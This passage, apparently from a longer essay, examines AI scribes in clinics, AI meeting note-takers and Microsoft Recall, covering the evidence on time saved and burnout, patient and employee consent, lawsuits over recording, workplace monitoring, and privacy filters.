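Correcting the draft takes time. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* liked the effect on their workload but complained that the notes were long and needed editing. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family physicians, found that the physicians also changed how they talked, saying things aloud for both the patient and the scribe. Police officers also learn to say things aloud for report-writing software. In a clinic, this can help the patient, who hears "your lungs sound clear" when the doctor says it for the note.

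### How many minutes scribes save

In the largest comparison, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received access to an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. They looked at how each group's figures changed over time, so lasting differences between clinicians, such as slow typing, would not distort the result. But clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to have a scribe, so something else that changed just as they adopted it could still distort the result.

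| Change compared with clinicians without a scribe | All adopters | Adopters who used it in at least half of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes, per 8 hours of scheduled patient time | 16.0 minutes less | 27.3 minutes less |
| All work in the electronic record, per 8 hours | 13.4 minutes less | 21.3 minutes less |
| Work in the record outside scheduled hours, per 8 hours | 3.1 minutes less (not significant) | 5.5 minutes less (not significant) |
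| Visits per week | 0.5 more | 1.0 more |

Shroff (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes*, gives the saving as 16 minutes per encounter, which can't be right. Clinicians who adopted the scribes had been spending about 2.7 hours on notes for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. If they saw 16 patients in that time, each note took about ten minutes, so a scribe couldn't have saved 16 minutes on each. The real saving would be about one minute per patient. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports a similar estimate of about a minute per visit from Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, after it gave a scribe to more than 7,000 physicians.

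About 32% of adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits, if the 452 clinicians whose level of use was unknown are counted as infrequent users. Among the 1,357 whose use was known, the share was 43%. Frequent users saved more time, but they may also be the people whom the scribe suited best, so a hospital can't assume that pushing everyone else to use it would save as much.

Some of the time saved on notes went to other work in the record, which Rotenstein and colleagues think may include checking notes and answering patients' messages. Some may have gone to extra visits, though the increase was small, at half a visit a week. None of the five health systems required clinicians to see more patients in return for the scribe, whereas Firm A filled the freed hours with new cases.

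*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller savings from a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The trial assigned 238 physicians to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of writing notes. Nabla reduced the time spent in notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, and DAX made no significant difference. According to 24x7, the time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, so a study without a control group would have overstated Nabla's effect.

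Simulations give much larger figures. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that scribes cut documentation time by 69% in simulated visits. Clinicians in real practices often have shortcuts already (56 of the 66 participants in a Wisconsin trial used templates), and those in the UCLA trial chose to record only about a third of their visits.

### Why burnout falls more than the minutes explain

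The reported effects on burnout look very large next to a saving of a minute per patient. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians in six US health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. HealthDay reports that the share at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, fell from 50.6% to 29.4% in 42 days.

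Part of the explanation is how the researchers measured burnout. Neither survey had a control group, and *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates both as at serious risk of bias. The percentages also depend on a burnout threshold, which many people can cross with only a small change in score. In Olson and colleagues' survey, burnout improved by an average of only 0.47 points on a ten-point scale. Of the 451 clinicians who enrolled, 179 did not complete both surveys. If burnout did not change among those 179 over the month, the share with burnout fell by about 8 points among everyone who enrolled, rather than 13.

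The randomised trials still found an improvement, so bad measurement can't fully explain it. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes giving 66 clinicians in Wisconsin a scribe in week 1, week 7 or week 13, chosen at random, so that those still waiting served as the comparison. Burnout fell by about 20% and work outside hours fell by half an hour, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). When the researchers left out the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction in work outside hours shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer significant. The saving in time spent on notes, about 20 minutes per eight-hour day, held up in a similar check.

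The UCLA results suggest that saving time isn't the main reason AI scribes reduce exhaustion. Physicians using DAX saved no significant time, yet their work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with the control group. Nabla did save time, but its effect on exhaustion was slightly smaller (0.23 points) and just short of statistical significance. If time savings were the main reason, Nabla should have reduced exhaustion more than DAX.

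A more likely explanation is that the scribe makes the work easier, even if it takes about as long. A doctor without one has to listen, think, type and remember, often while facing a screen, whereas a doctor with one can look at the patient and correct a draft afterwards. The record system's logs might show similar total times for both, even though the second doctor had an easier day. This fits Olson and colleagues' survey, in which the largest improvements were in the mental effort of writing notes (2.64 points out of 10) and the ability to give patients undivided attention (2.05 points). Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-system study, also thinks the time saved is unlikely to account fully for the change in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*.

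Expectation probably contributes too. Clinicians in all these trials knew whether they had a scribe, and those in Wisconsin had to be willing to use one. People who get a tool they asked for may report feeling better for a while. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) found that burnout fell with both products it tested, while work outside hours barely changed. It can't show how much of the fall in burnout came from expectation, because all 160 clinicians used one scribe or the other.

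So clinicians do get relief, even if most of it doesn't show up in measurements of time saved. In Wisconsin, nearly all of the ten participants interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the software. Clinicians who value it that much have a reason to hope their patients will consent to its use.

### Clinicians who feel they can't refuse

Some clinicians have less choice than those volunteers. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) quotes Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Kaiser's psychiatry service in Oakland and a union steward, who decided not to use Abridge, the scribe Kaiser provides. She says that Kaiser has required staff to see more patients in recent years, and that managers often recommend Abridge when they investigate somebody for late notes. She calls this coercive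 because staff must "either lose their job or use the software". Kaiser says that the tool supports doctors' wellbeing by reducing their documentation work, and that doctors and patients have received it well.

Marcucci-Morris sits on a bargaining committee, so she has a side in the dispute, and nobody has counted how many of her colleagues feel the same way. If her account is right, Kaiser, like Firm B, sets both the caseload and the deadline that make the recorder hard to refuse. But it may have raised the caseload for reasons unrelated to software.

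A therapist who uses the scribe has to ask the patient for permission. Several Kaiser clinicians told The Markup that the request doesn't cover how long the recordings are kept, where they are stored or who can open them, partly because Kaiser hasn't told the clinicians either.

### What patients get, and what they would agree to

AI scribes have some benefits for patients. Afshar and Baumann report interviews with 20 patients, who said that clinicians were more attentive and explained things more clearly, and that the notes were easier to read and act on. The researchers had invited 856 people, so those 20 may be unusually enthusiastic, but clinicians can obviously make more eye contact when they don't have to type. Patients elsewhere hoped that a fuller note would help them remember what the doctor had said.

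*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of patients' consent to AI scribes. The researchers observed and interviewed 18 clinicians who were trying out a scribe at NYU Langone Health in New York. They also used a commercial research app to survey 103 patients who said they had experience of a scribe. They paid each patient $30 for an hour-long survey about real and hypothetical visits.

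About three-quarters of the 103 patients (74.8%) were comfortable with their physician using an AI scribe. When given a brief description of the technology, 84 (81.6%) consented. Only 57 (55.3%) consented when given a longer description that covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved. Roughly a third of those who agreed after the brief description would therefore have refused if they had known more.

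The longer text changed several things at once, so the study can't show which of them discouraged people. The patients' other answers suggest it was the company's involvement, since 59.2% did not want their data to go to the scribe's vendor. At least 96% said that how the audio was used, where it went and who had access to it were each important to their decision. Kaiser's clinicians say they can't give these details.

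Comfort also depended on what the software was used for. While 63.1% were comfortable with it writing routine notes, only 42.7% accepted it for planning treatment and 30.1% for diagnosis. A patient's consent to note-taking therefore doesn't necessarily cover an upgrade that suggests diagnoses.

The sample was small, mostly college-educated and almost entirely made up of native English speakers, so other patients might answer differently. Refusing is also easy in a survey. The students choosing a digital wallet showed that people often give away data they say they want to protect.

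Almost nobody refuses in real clinics. In the Wisconsin trial, 22 patients declined and 99.92% agreed. Lawrence and colleagues cite a Kaiser evaluation of 2.5 million uses, in which clinics gave notice through signs or a spoken explanation and fewer than 0.5% refused. Surveys therefore probably exaggerate patients' worries to some extent, but a difference between what people say and what they do can't explain the gap between the 81.6% and the 55.3%, because both figures came from the same survey of the same people. A refusal rate under 0.5% is convincing evidence of acceptance only if the patients had heard what the longer text contained.

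### Who asks, and how long it takes

Lawrence and colleagues found that clinicians most often get consent by asking aloud at the start of the visit. One physician in the study identified the problem with this by asking, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" The patient may be undressed, worried, or about to ask for a prescription, so refusing can feel risky even if the doctor makes no threat.

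Many patients agree out of kindness. One physician reported that they say, "Anything to help you, Doc." Unlike the student who gave up friends' privacy for a small reward, these patients give up their own privacy as a favour to someone they trust. Their consent can be valid, but it covers only the favour they have in mind.

Asking for consent properly also takes time. If a scribe saves one minute per patient, a clinician who spends a minute explaining storage, access and the vendor's role saves no time. One physician called an explanation on top of the consent question "a waste of time" when every second of a visit counts. Clinicians therefore have a reason to keep the request short, and more patients accept a short request.

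Asking for consent at the front desk or online takes the doctor out of the conversation, and some patients in the study preferred it for that reason. But people agree to forms without reading them. Lawrence and colleagues recommend explaining the scribe before the visit and briefly confirming consent in the room. This would save the clinician time during the visit and let patients refuse from home. They also want permission for the scribe to be separate from the general consent to treatment, which patients can hardly refuse.

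Clinics differ in how often they ask for consent. UC San Diego Health requires annual written consent as well as verbal consent, according to a summary by Briefly. In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, a survey of about 54 patients, 24 wanted the clinic to ask every time it used an AI scribe, and only six were content to agree once for all future visits. Asking every time seems sensible, since patients don't know in advance what they will need to tell a doctor at later visits.

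### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, a clinic belonging to Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, recorded Jose Saucedo's appointment in July 2025, and he found out when he read his notes from the visit. Saucedo says nobody asked for his consent. He filed a proposed class action that November. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

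*Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports the more troubling allegation that Sharp also documented consent patients had never given. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the claim is that notes generated by the scribe, Abridge, falsely stated that patients had agreed. Sharp has declined to comment on the litigation. The case was still open in April 2026, when patients brought a similar suit against two other Californian providers, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. Holland & Knight listed the Sharp case in a review in May 2026.

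If the allegation is true, an auditor can't find the problem by reading a clinic's own records. Suppose clinicians record 1,000 visits and forget to ask for consent in 50 of them. If the software adds a sentence about consent to every draft, and busy clinicians sign without deleting it, all 1,000 notes will show consent. According to the suit, as reported by ArcaMax, state law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so those 50 lapses could cost $250,000.

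A clinic could avoid this by leaving the consent line blank for the clinician to complete. Better still, the clinician could ask the patient to confirm their agreement once the recording starts, and the clinic could keep those few seconds after deleting the rest. The clip would show that somebody asked, though not how much the patient understood. Illinois police do something similar when they record a victim's request before turning off a body camera. Clinicians wouldn't need to write the question themselves, since Abridge's website offers consent scripts, according to EMARKETER.

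Patients may not be able to check the recording themselves. According to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, a Washington State judge ruled in 2026 that patients have no right to the audio, reasoning that it serves administrative purposes and resembles handwritten notes. The comparison is a poor one because the audio contains everything the patient said, not just what the doctor chose to write down.

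### Sensitive topics

Some patients say they would hold back if they knew a scribe was running. In Lawrence and colleagues' survey, 63.1% of patients said a scribe would not change their behaviour during a routine physical examination. But 35.0% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illegal activity. A doctor who doesn't hear about drug use may prescribe something dangerous, so the recording can harm a patient's care even if nobody misuses it.

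A pause button is the simplest remedy, but like the switch on a body camera, it depends on the person who controls it. It works well if the patient asks for a pause before saying something sensitive. More often, the disclosure comes without warning. A woman who has come about headaches might mention in passing that her husband hits her, and the scribe will have recorded the most dangerous sentence before the doctor can reach the phone. The doctor would then have to delete it from the audio and transcript as well as the draft. Pausing also leaves the doctor to write up the most delicate part of the visit by hand, which is work the scribe was supposed to save.

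Some clinicians in New York left the scribe off when they had a "gut feeling" that a patient wouldn't like it. This is considerate, but it depends on how well the doctor reads people, and reserved patients may be the hardest to read. Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients agree to recording in some contexts, such as routine visits, but not in others, such as mental health assessments. Such a rule reliably covers the psychiatrist's office, but the patient with headaches would still need the pause button.

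A recording of a consultation can include private details about people other than the patient. Someone describing stress at home may talk about a partner's drinking without the partner ever knowing. When the patient is a child, the parent consents and the clinician gets the note, but it is the child who loses privacy. Doctors have always written down what patients say about their families, but they used to write a line or two rather than keep a word-for-word copy.

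### Keeping and reusing the recording

According to GLACIS's *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, when Saucedo complained, the clinic allegedly apologised but told him that the audio would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and that the clinic couldn't delete it sooner. GLACIS is itself a vendor with an interest in such stories. A patient who can't have the recording deleted doesn't really have the right to withdraw. A product team told one physician in New York that data could stay in storage for up to a year while the team studied transcripts to improve the technology.

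It is reasonable to keep the audio for a short time so that doctors can check the draft note. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and a doctor who doubts a dose in the draft may want to hear what was said. That need ends soon after the doctor signs the note, so it can justify keeping the audio for days but hardly for a year.

Product development is the secondary use that has gone furthest in court. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, November 2026) reports a suit claiming that Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio let Abridge improve its products using recordings of families without proper consent. The parent who sued says that nobody mentioned the scribe and that the children's care included mental health services. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.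 *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a separate suit in Pennsylvania, which claims that providers' use of AI breaks the state's wiretapping law.

Billing has attracted less attention. In the Wisconsin trial, professional coders scored how well the diagnoses on bills matched the notes, and visits with an AI scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for those without. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that AI scribes brought in an extra $167 a month per clinician, from additional visits or from fuller notes that support higher charges. It is legitimate to charge correctly for work a doctor did, but a patient who agrees to recording as a favour to the doctor is unlikely to expect a larger bill. The Wisconsin health system also reports saving $4.4 million by cutting the number of clinicians with remote human scribes from 250 to 35.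 Some patients there had therefore already had a stranger taking notes on their visits, so switching to an AI scribe changes their privacy less than it appears to.

Hospitals can also use the notes to judge the clinicians who sign them. Afshar and Baumann's team had a language model score 7,966 notes for qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness, and found stigmatising language in 12. The researchers were checking the quality of the documentation, and patients benefit if a hospital catches a note that insults them. But if managers sorted the same scores by clinician, they would be using AI to monitor a team.

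Clinicians in New York worried more about lawsuits. A patient might mention chest pain while leaving, and a doctor who types the note from memory might omit it. The scribe would probably include it, which could save the patient's life if the doctor reads the draft carefully. If the doctor deletes the line without following it up, the transcript will still contain it. But if transcripts are deleted after 30 days, the best evidence of what the patient said would normally be gone before they thought of suing.

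## AI note-takers and call recording at work

A patient in a consulting room can usually see who is using the scribe, but in an online meeting of ten people, any one of them may be using an AI note-taker that records the other nine.

### How a note-taker joins a call

A user typically starts by linking the note-taker to a digital calendar. Scassa explains in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that Otter.ai, one of the best-known products, can then scan the calendar, join scheduled meetings, transcribe and summarise them, and share the results with other participants. The user doesn't have to do anything else. Otter appears in the call as an extra participant, usually called a bot.

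*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the AI note-taker Granola captures sound from the user's own microphone and speakers, so no bot appears in the meeting, and that the company markets this as an advantage. Granola offers notices, such as a message in the meeting chat, but the user has to turn them on.

Default settings do much to determine who is recorded. The note-taker may join every meeting in the calendar or only those the user picks. Otter can email the other participants in advance, but this is off by default, according to eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*. According to the law firm MoFo, some products let only the host or the subscriber control the note-taker, while others let anyone pause or stop it. Other settings determine who receives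 the notes and whether the vendor may train its models on the conversation. Someone who installs the app to avoid typing minutes probably keeps most of the defaults.

### What engineers agreed to

In *AutoMeet*, Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025) showed a prototype note-taker to engineers in automotive research and development and collected 42 survey replies. On average, the engineers spent 51% of their working time in meetings and estimated that only 38.5% of meetings produced any minutes. Fourteen blamed the missing minutes on a lack of time, and eight said it was hard to discuss something and write it down at the same time.

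They expected that a finished system, with minutes everyone could search, would let them cancel about a fifth of their meetings. That would save about 10.5% of working time, or roughly four hours in a 40-hour week. But this is a forecast based on a prototype, and it depends on people cancelling the meetings.

The researchers also asked whether staff would let the company record their meetings if it deleted each recording after processing and used it for nothing else. The 41 answers averaged 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). The mean and spread imply that about 25 people chose 1 and at most three chose 4.

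That is strong support, but only for the offer described in the question. A company that kept the recordings for a year, or used them in appraisals, couldn't cite it as evidence of consent. When asked for reasons against recording, 12 people mentioned personal, sensitive or confidential information. Four feared deliberate misuse beyond the agreed purpose, four thought recording would inhibit open discussion, and four disliked having a permanent record of statements that nobody meant to be final. Another four simply felt uncomfortable.

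The engineers rated four privacy features from 1 (very important) to 6 (not important). They rated an easy way to start and stop recording as most important, at 1.76, just ahead of a filter that automatically removes personal data, at 1.87. Deleting the recording afterwards tied for last, at 2.58. They may prefer keeping something off the recording to relying on a promise to delete it.

The promise of deletion also covered only the recording, while the minutes would go into a database that staff could search through a chatbot. Baeuerle and colleagues instructed the language model to leave out names, and they found no private data when they checked more than 20 summaries by hand. But some respondents wanted the database to show whether a statement came from an intern or a senior expert. This would help readers judge the information, and it would also identify the intern in a team that had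 only one.

### The Ontario hospital breach

An employer can hardly promise to delete a recording held by a vendor it never chose. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes a doctor who left a hospital in June 2023 but kept receiving invitations to its hepatology rounds, online meetings where doctors discuss patients with liver disease. He had joined the group with his personal email address, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him.

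In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own device. On 23 September the software found the invitation in his calendar, joined the rounds without notice and recorded the doctors discussing seven patients, including their names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital found out when Otter automatically emailed participants a summary and access to the transcript.

The hospital told the 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 had apparently left the hospital. The hospital also told the former doctor to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he did not respond to that request. When the commissioner's office wrote to the hospital in October 2025, more than a year after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that Otter had deleted anything. The office said the hospital should have asked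 Otter directly.

An old invitation let Otter take notes on the meeting without consent, though nobody intended to spy. The doctors in the meeting hadn't asked for notes, and the patients weren't there to object. The hospital has since blocked Otter on its network, but a former employee's account could still join from outside. The commissioner's office recommended a better safeguard, a virtual lobby where the host must admit each participant by hand. This would catch a visible bot, but not software that records from a participant's own computer.

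### The lawsuit against Otter

Justin Brewer, the first person to sue in the current case, had no Otter account but had joined a Zoom call where Otter's note-taker was running, according to Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*. The case now combines several proposed class actions. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' allegations that Otter joins meetings automatically, creates voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings, and trains its models on the recordings.

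Otter's privacy policy leaves it to customers to get consent from their co-workers and anyone else on the call. The plaintiffs object that few participants ever see this policy. Readers of the policy will also find it hard to tell how long Otter keeps a conversation. Otter may keep data for as long as its purposes require, and a separate passage lists training AI as one of those purposes, so the storage has no obvious end date. The engineers in AutoMeet had agreed to nearly the opposite terms.

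Otter argues that it merely provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host. This has some merit, since nobody expects a tape recorder manufacturer to get permission from everyone its customers record. But the manufacturer doesn't receive a copy of the tape. If Otter uses conversations to develop its own products, it is no longer acting only for the account holder. The account holder also can't consent on behalf of everyone else in the meeting.

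In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping and privacy claims against Otter.ai proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that she dismissed the claim of unauthorised computer access and found that several plaintiffs had not adequately shown a reasonable expectation of privacy.

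Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the judge decided only that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, which leaves open what Otter actually did. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling by describing the court as holding that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper.

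### Notes that reach the wrong person

A recording can also cause trouble when the vendor does nothing unusual with it. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist at an American engineering firm, lost her job in a remote meeting in February 2025. After she left the call, her colleagues kept talking and the note-taker, Fireflies.ai, kept transcribing. Clifford Chance reports that it then gave her the transcript, in which someone hoped that her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. The Los Angeles news site LAist mentions another case in which talk recorded after a participant had left killed a business deal.

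Dismissed employees rarely get evidence of what their managers said after they left, so automatic sharing may have helped Waninger, even though it embarrassed her former colleagues. Switching it off would protect everyone's private remarks, but in a case like hers it would also leave the transcript with only the people being sued.

### Joining as consent

In *Overhearing LLM Agents*, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025) describe two common ways to handle people who might object to recording. A system can record only if everyone agrees, or it can record by default and assume that anyone who objects will stay away, which treats joining the call as consent.

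This saves time, and a visible bot at least gives people a chance to object. Courts sometimes accept similar reasoning. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* cites a 2023 California case in which a plaintiff's implied consent to call recording defeated privacy claims. But joining a work meeting does badly on each test of meaningful consent.

A bot in the participant list shows people that a meeting is being recorded, but not who will keep the recording or why. Bleicher and Landis describe a similar complaint from a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound, an AI company. She heard that the call would be recorded, but not that an outside company would keep her words to improve its models. When someone uses Granola, the other participants may not even know that the meeting is being recorded.

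Joining a meeting isn't specific consent, because someone who needs to discuss a budget can't accept AI-written minutes but refuse to let the meeting data train AI models. Granola allegedly uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models by default on some plans. Its customers can opt out, but participants without an account can't. People who use a product themselves are in a different position. In July 2026, a court found that plaintiffs in a case about Google's Gemini assistant could not seek an injunction because they could disable the features they objected to.

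Refusing to be recorded can be hard when a meeting is part of someone's job, because an employee who leaves misses the discussion and may look uncooperative. Leaving is also a poor way to withdraw consent, since everything the person has already said stays in the transcript. Employees therefore stay on the call because they need to attend, and their presence is little evidence of what they think of the recording.

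Some people with enough authority refuse AI note-takers. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers have begun removing the bots before meetings start. A trainee could hardly remove a bot that their manager had brought.

Requiring everyone to agree has its own problems. If five of the 41 engineers in AutoMeet were picked at random for a meeting, there would be only about a 7% chance that all five had given a plain yes, but at least a 67% chance that none had given a plain no. Whether they could record the meeting would therefore depend mostly on how the rule treated people who hesitate. A single objector would also know that their refusal was making colleagues write minutes by hand. A private vote before the meeting would help, as long as the host learned only the result and the group was large enough to hide who had voted no.

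Zhu and Callison-Burch suggest research into software that leaves out only the people who object. This would protect an objector's voice, but other people's replies may still reveal what the objector said. For example, "I don't think the merger is doomed, Anna" suggests that Anna said it was. Baeuerle and colleagues propose recording only presentations and taking minutes of discussions by hand. This protects discussions, where people are most likely to say something unguarded, but engineers also find discussions the hardest part of a meeting to write down.

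### From notes to scores

Software that can follow a meeting well enough to summarise it can also assess the people in it. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that joins Zoom as a participant, compares the discussion with a document and speaks up if nobody corrects a mistake. In live sessions with 23 people, 163 of its 164 interventions were correct or partially correct. Such an agent could save a team from building a plan on the wrong figure. But it works from a transcript labelled by speaker, so an employer who kept its findings could also count how many mistakes it had caught from each person. The researchers didn't design it for that, but it would take very little extra software.

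Co-op Legal Services, part of the British Co-op grocery and funerals group, uses an OpenAI system to record and analyse calls about wills, probate and estates, according to a Guardian report summarised in Rose's *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (2026). The system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass and fail scores for staff. *'You Are Being Watched'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the monitoring had begun a couple of months earlier and affected dozens of staff. The firm also used the data to look for ways to increase sales.

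The firm says reviewing every conversation helps it keep standards consistent and coach its staff, and that people still make the judgements. It had received no formal complaints or grievances, and staff had not mentioned the system negatively in a recent survey. A whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian", and an employee told The Guardian that it felt very different from having somebody listen occasionally to check compliance. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union warned that automated monitoring could intensify people's work and lead employers to rely too much on systems that nobody can hold to account.

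The lack of grievances is weak evidence that staff accept the scoring. The system was new, and the employee who criticised it did so anonymously, which an ordinary grievance doesn't allow. But that criticism doesn't show that most staff object. The firm could find out with an anonymous survey about the scoring.

Reviewing every call can be fairer than reviewing a handful, because a manager who hears only two calls may catch someone on a bad morning. But it also creates far more opportunities for error. If software judges each of 50 criteria correctly 98% of the time, a call handler who does everything right would get a perfect score on only about 36% of calls. Random errors would largely even out over hundreds of calls, but consistent ones wouldn't, so software that marked down silences could give the lowest scores to the people who were most patient with grieving callers.

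The system spares managers from listening to calls, but it doesn't obviously spare the call handlers any work. Callers, some of whom have just lost a relative, have even less say than the handlers. They might reasonably expect a law firm to check the quality of its advice, but they are less likely to expect their conversation to help sell its services.

### Help and monitoring in one headset

Burger King's assistant, Patty, helps staff and monitors their manners through the same headset. Tech Times UK reports that the company announced in February 2026 that it would connect Patty to employees' headsets in hundreds of American restaurants. The software can detect phrases such as "please", "thank you" and "welcome" when staff speak to customers. Burger King says this is meant to help managers understand service patterns and coach their teams, not to score employees for using particular phrases.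 It was piloting the headset in 500 restaurants and planned to make it available across the US by the end of 2026.

If Burger King keeps to that, managers will see something closer to a restaurant's average than a record of each person's manners. This may not protect employees much in a small restaurant, because when only two people are taking orders, a manager who sees few thank-yous can guess who isn't saying them. Meaningful consent would also require separate switches, so that an employee could use the assistant without having it listen for courtesy. The company could easily offer that if the courtesy data is secondary to helping staff.

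The DeGroote School of Business at McMaster University in Canada describes union agreements that restrict managers from using performance data to discipline workers, and one that forbids keyword searches to track calls. A ban on keyword searches would cover software that counts "please" and "thank you", but it might not cover a language model that rates empathy without looking for any particular word. Limits on what managers may do with a score will probably remain effective longer than limits on how the software produces it.

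### Whether people speak less freely

Four engineers thought recording would inhibit open discussion, but AutoMeet did not measure what people said in recorded meetings. Zhu and Callison-Burch cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents would be comfortable with an "always-listening" device, though people can still speak their minds when they are uncomfortable.

Schlund and Zitek came closer to measuring it when they counted students' ideas, but they had no unmonitored group for comparison. A note-taker that makes no comments during a meeting may have a smaller effect than their critical monitors did, or none.

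The leaked transcripts even suggest the opposite. The people discussing Waninger's replacement spoke freely while Fireflies was transcribing them, presumably because they had forgotten about it or didn't expect her to see the result. People who forget about a recorder won't be cautious around it, but they also can't pause it before saying something private. After a transcript leaks, they may become more guarded than before. If so, a study of a newly installed note-taker could easily miss the effect.

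A company could measure candour by asking staff to write down their doubts about a project privately before each meeting. An outside researcher would switch on the note-taker in half the meetings, chosen at random, and announce it at the start, then ask participants afterwards which doubts they had raised. If people raised 60% of their doubts in the unrecorded meetings and 45% in the recorded ones, the company would be hearing a quarter fewer doubts when it recorded. It could then compare that loss with the time staff saved on minutes.

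## Microsoft Recall and automatic filters

Recall, a feature of Microsoft's Windows 11, takes screenshots for as long as a person uses their computer, whereas an AI note-taker runs only for the length of a meeting. The screenshots let the person search later for anything they have seen. Nobody could pause Recall before every private moment in a working day, so it relies heavily on software to filter those moments out.

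Recall spares people the chore of finding things again. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* gives the example of someone who saw a red sofa online and has forgotten where. If they search for "sofa", Recall should bring up a picture of the page. No employer created this chore to make recording attractive, so Recall is closer to Firm A than to Firm B. The person who gets the convenience is also the main person recorded, though Recall can also capture other people's messages when they appear on the screen.

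### From withdrawal to opt-in

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that it would take snapshots every few seconds, encrypt them and keep them on the computer. But the encryption covered only the disk as a whole, so it protected a stolen laptop that was switched off, but other programs could read the files once the owner had logged in. Researchers soon found that Recall's database was plain text, and Willison (2024), in *1st June 2024*, passed on a warning that malware could target a single file full of valuable information. According to the blogger Voss, the researcher Alexander Hagenah published a tool that extracted the database with little effort.

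Microsoft withdrew Recall before its planned launch in June 2024. Willison's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* lists the main changes Microsoft promised: users would have to opt in, Recall would encrypt the database and search index separately, and searching would require Windows Hello, the system's face-recognition sign-in. Microsoft released a redesigned test version that November and the general version in April 2025.

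In 2026, Microsoft's support pages still call Recall a preview. It needs a recent computer with a chip for running AI locally, and The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reported in September that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it. The article also reported that the researcher who broke the first version had accessed the new version's data from an ordinary Windows login. Microsoft replied that the feature was designed to work this way. *Windows 11* (2026), a German news item from November, reports that Microsoft apparently plans a wider release after some changes. ChatGPT's Mac app gained a similar memory of the user's activity in August, according to Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity*.

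### What Recall leaves out

Users can list applications and websites that Recall should never save. This keeps a bank or clinic site out of Recall only if they think to list it in advance. If they forget, they can later delete all snapshots of that site at once. A badge on the Recall icon shows when they are on a filtered site, much like the recording light that truckers wanted on their dashcams.

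Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* explains that website filtering works only in Edge, Chrome, Firefox and Opera, and only for the active tab. A filtered site's name can still appear in the row of open tabs or in the browsing history, and its content can appear when another page embeds it. A snapshot of a spreadsheet might therefore show that the user also had a clinic's website open.

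Recall skips private browsing windows by default in those four browsers and in most others built on Chromium, the software underlying Chrome. It also doesn't record sound or continuous video.

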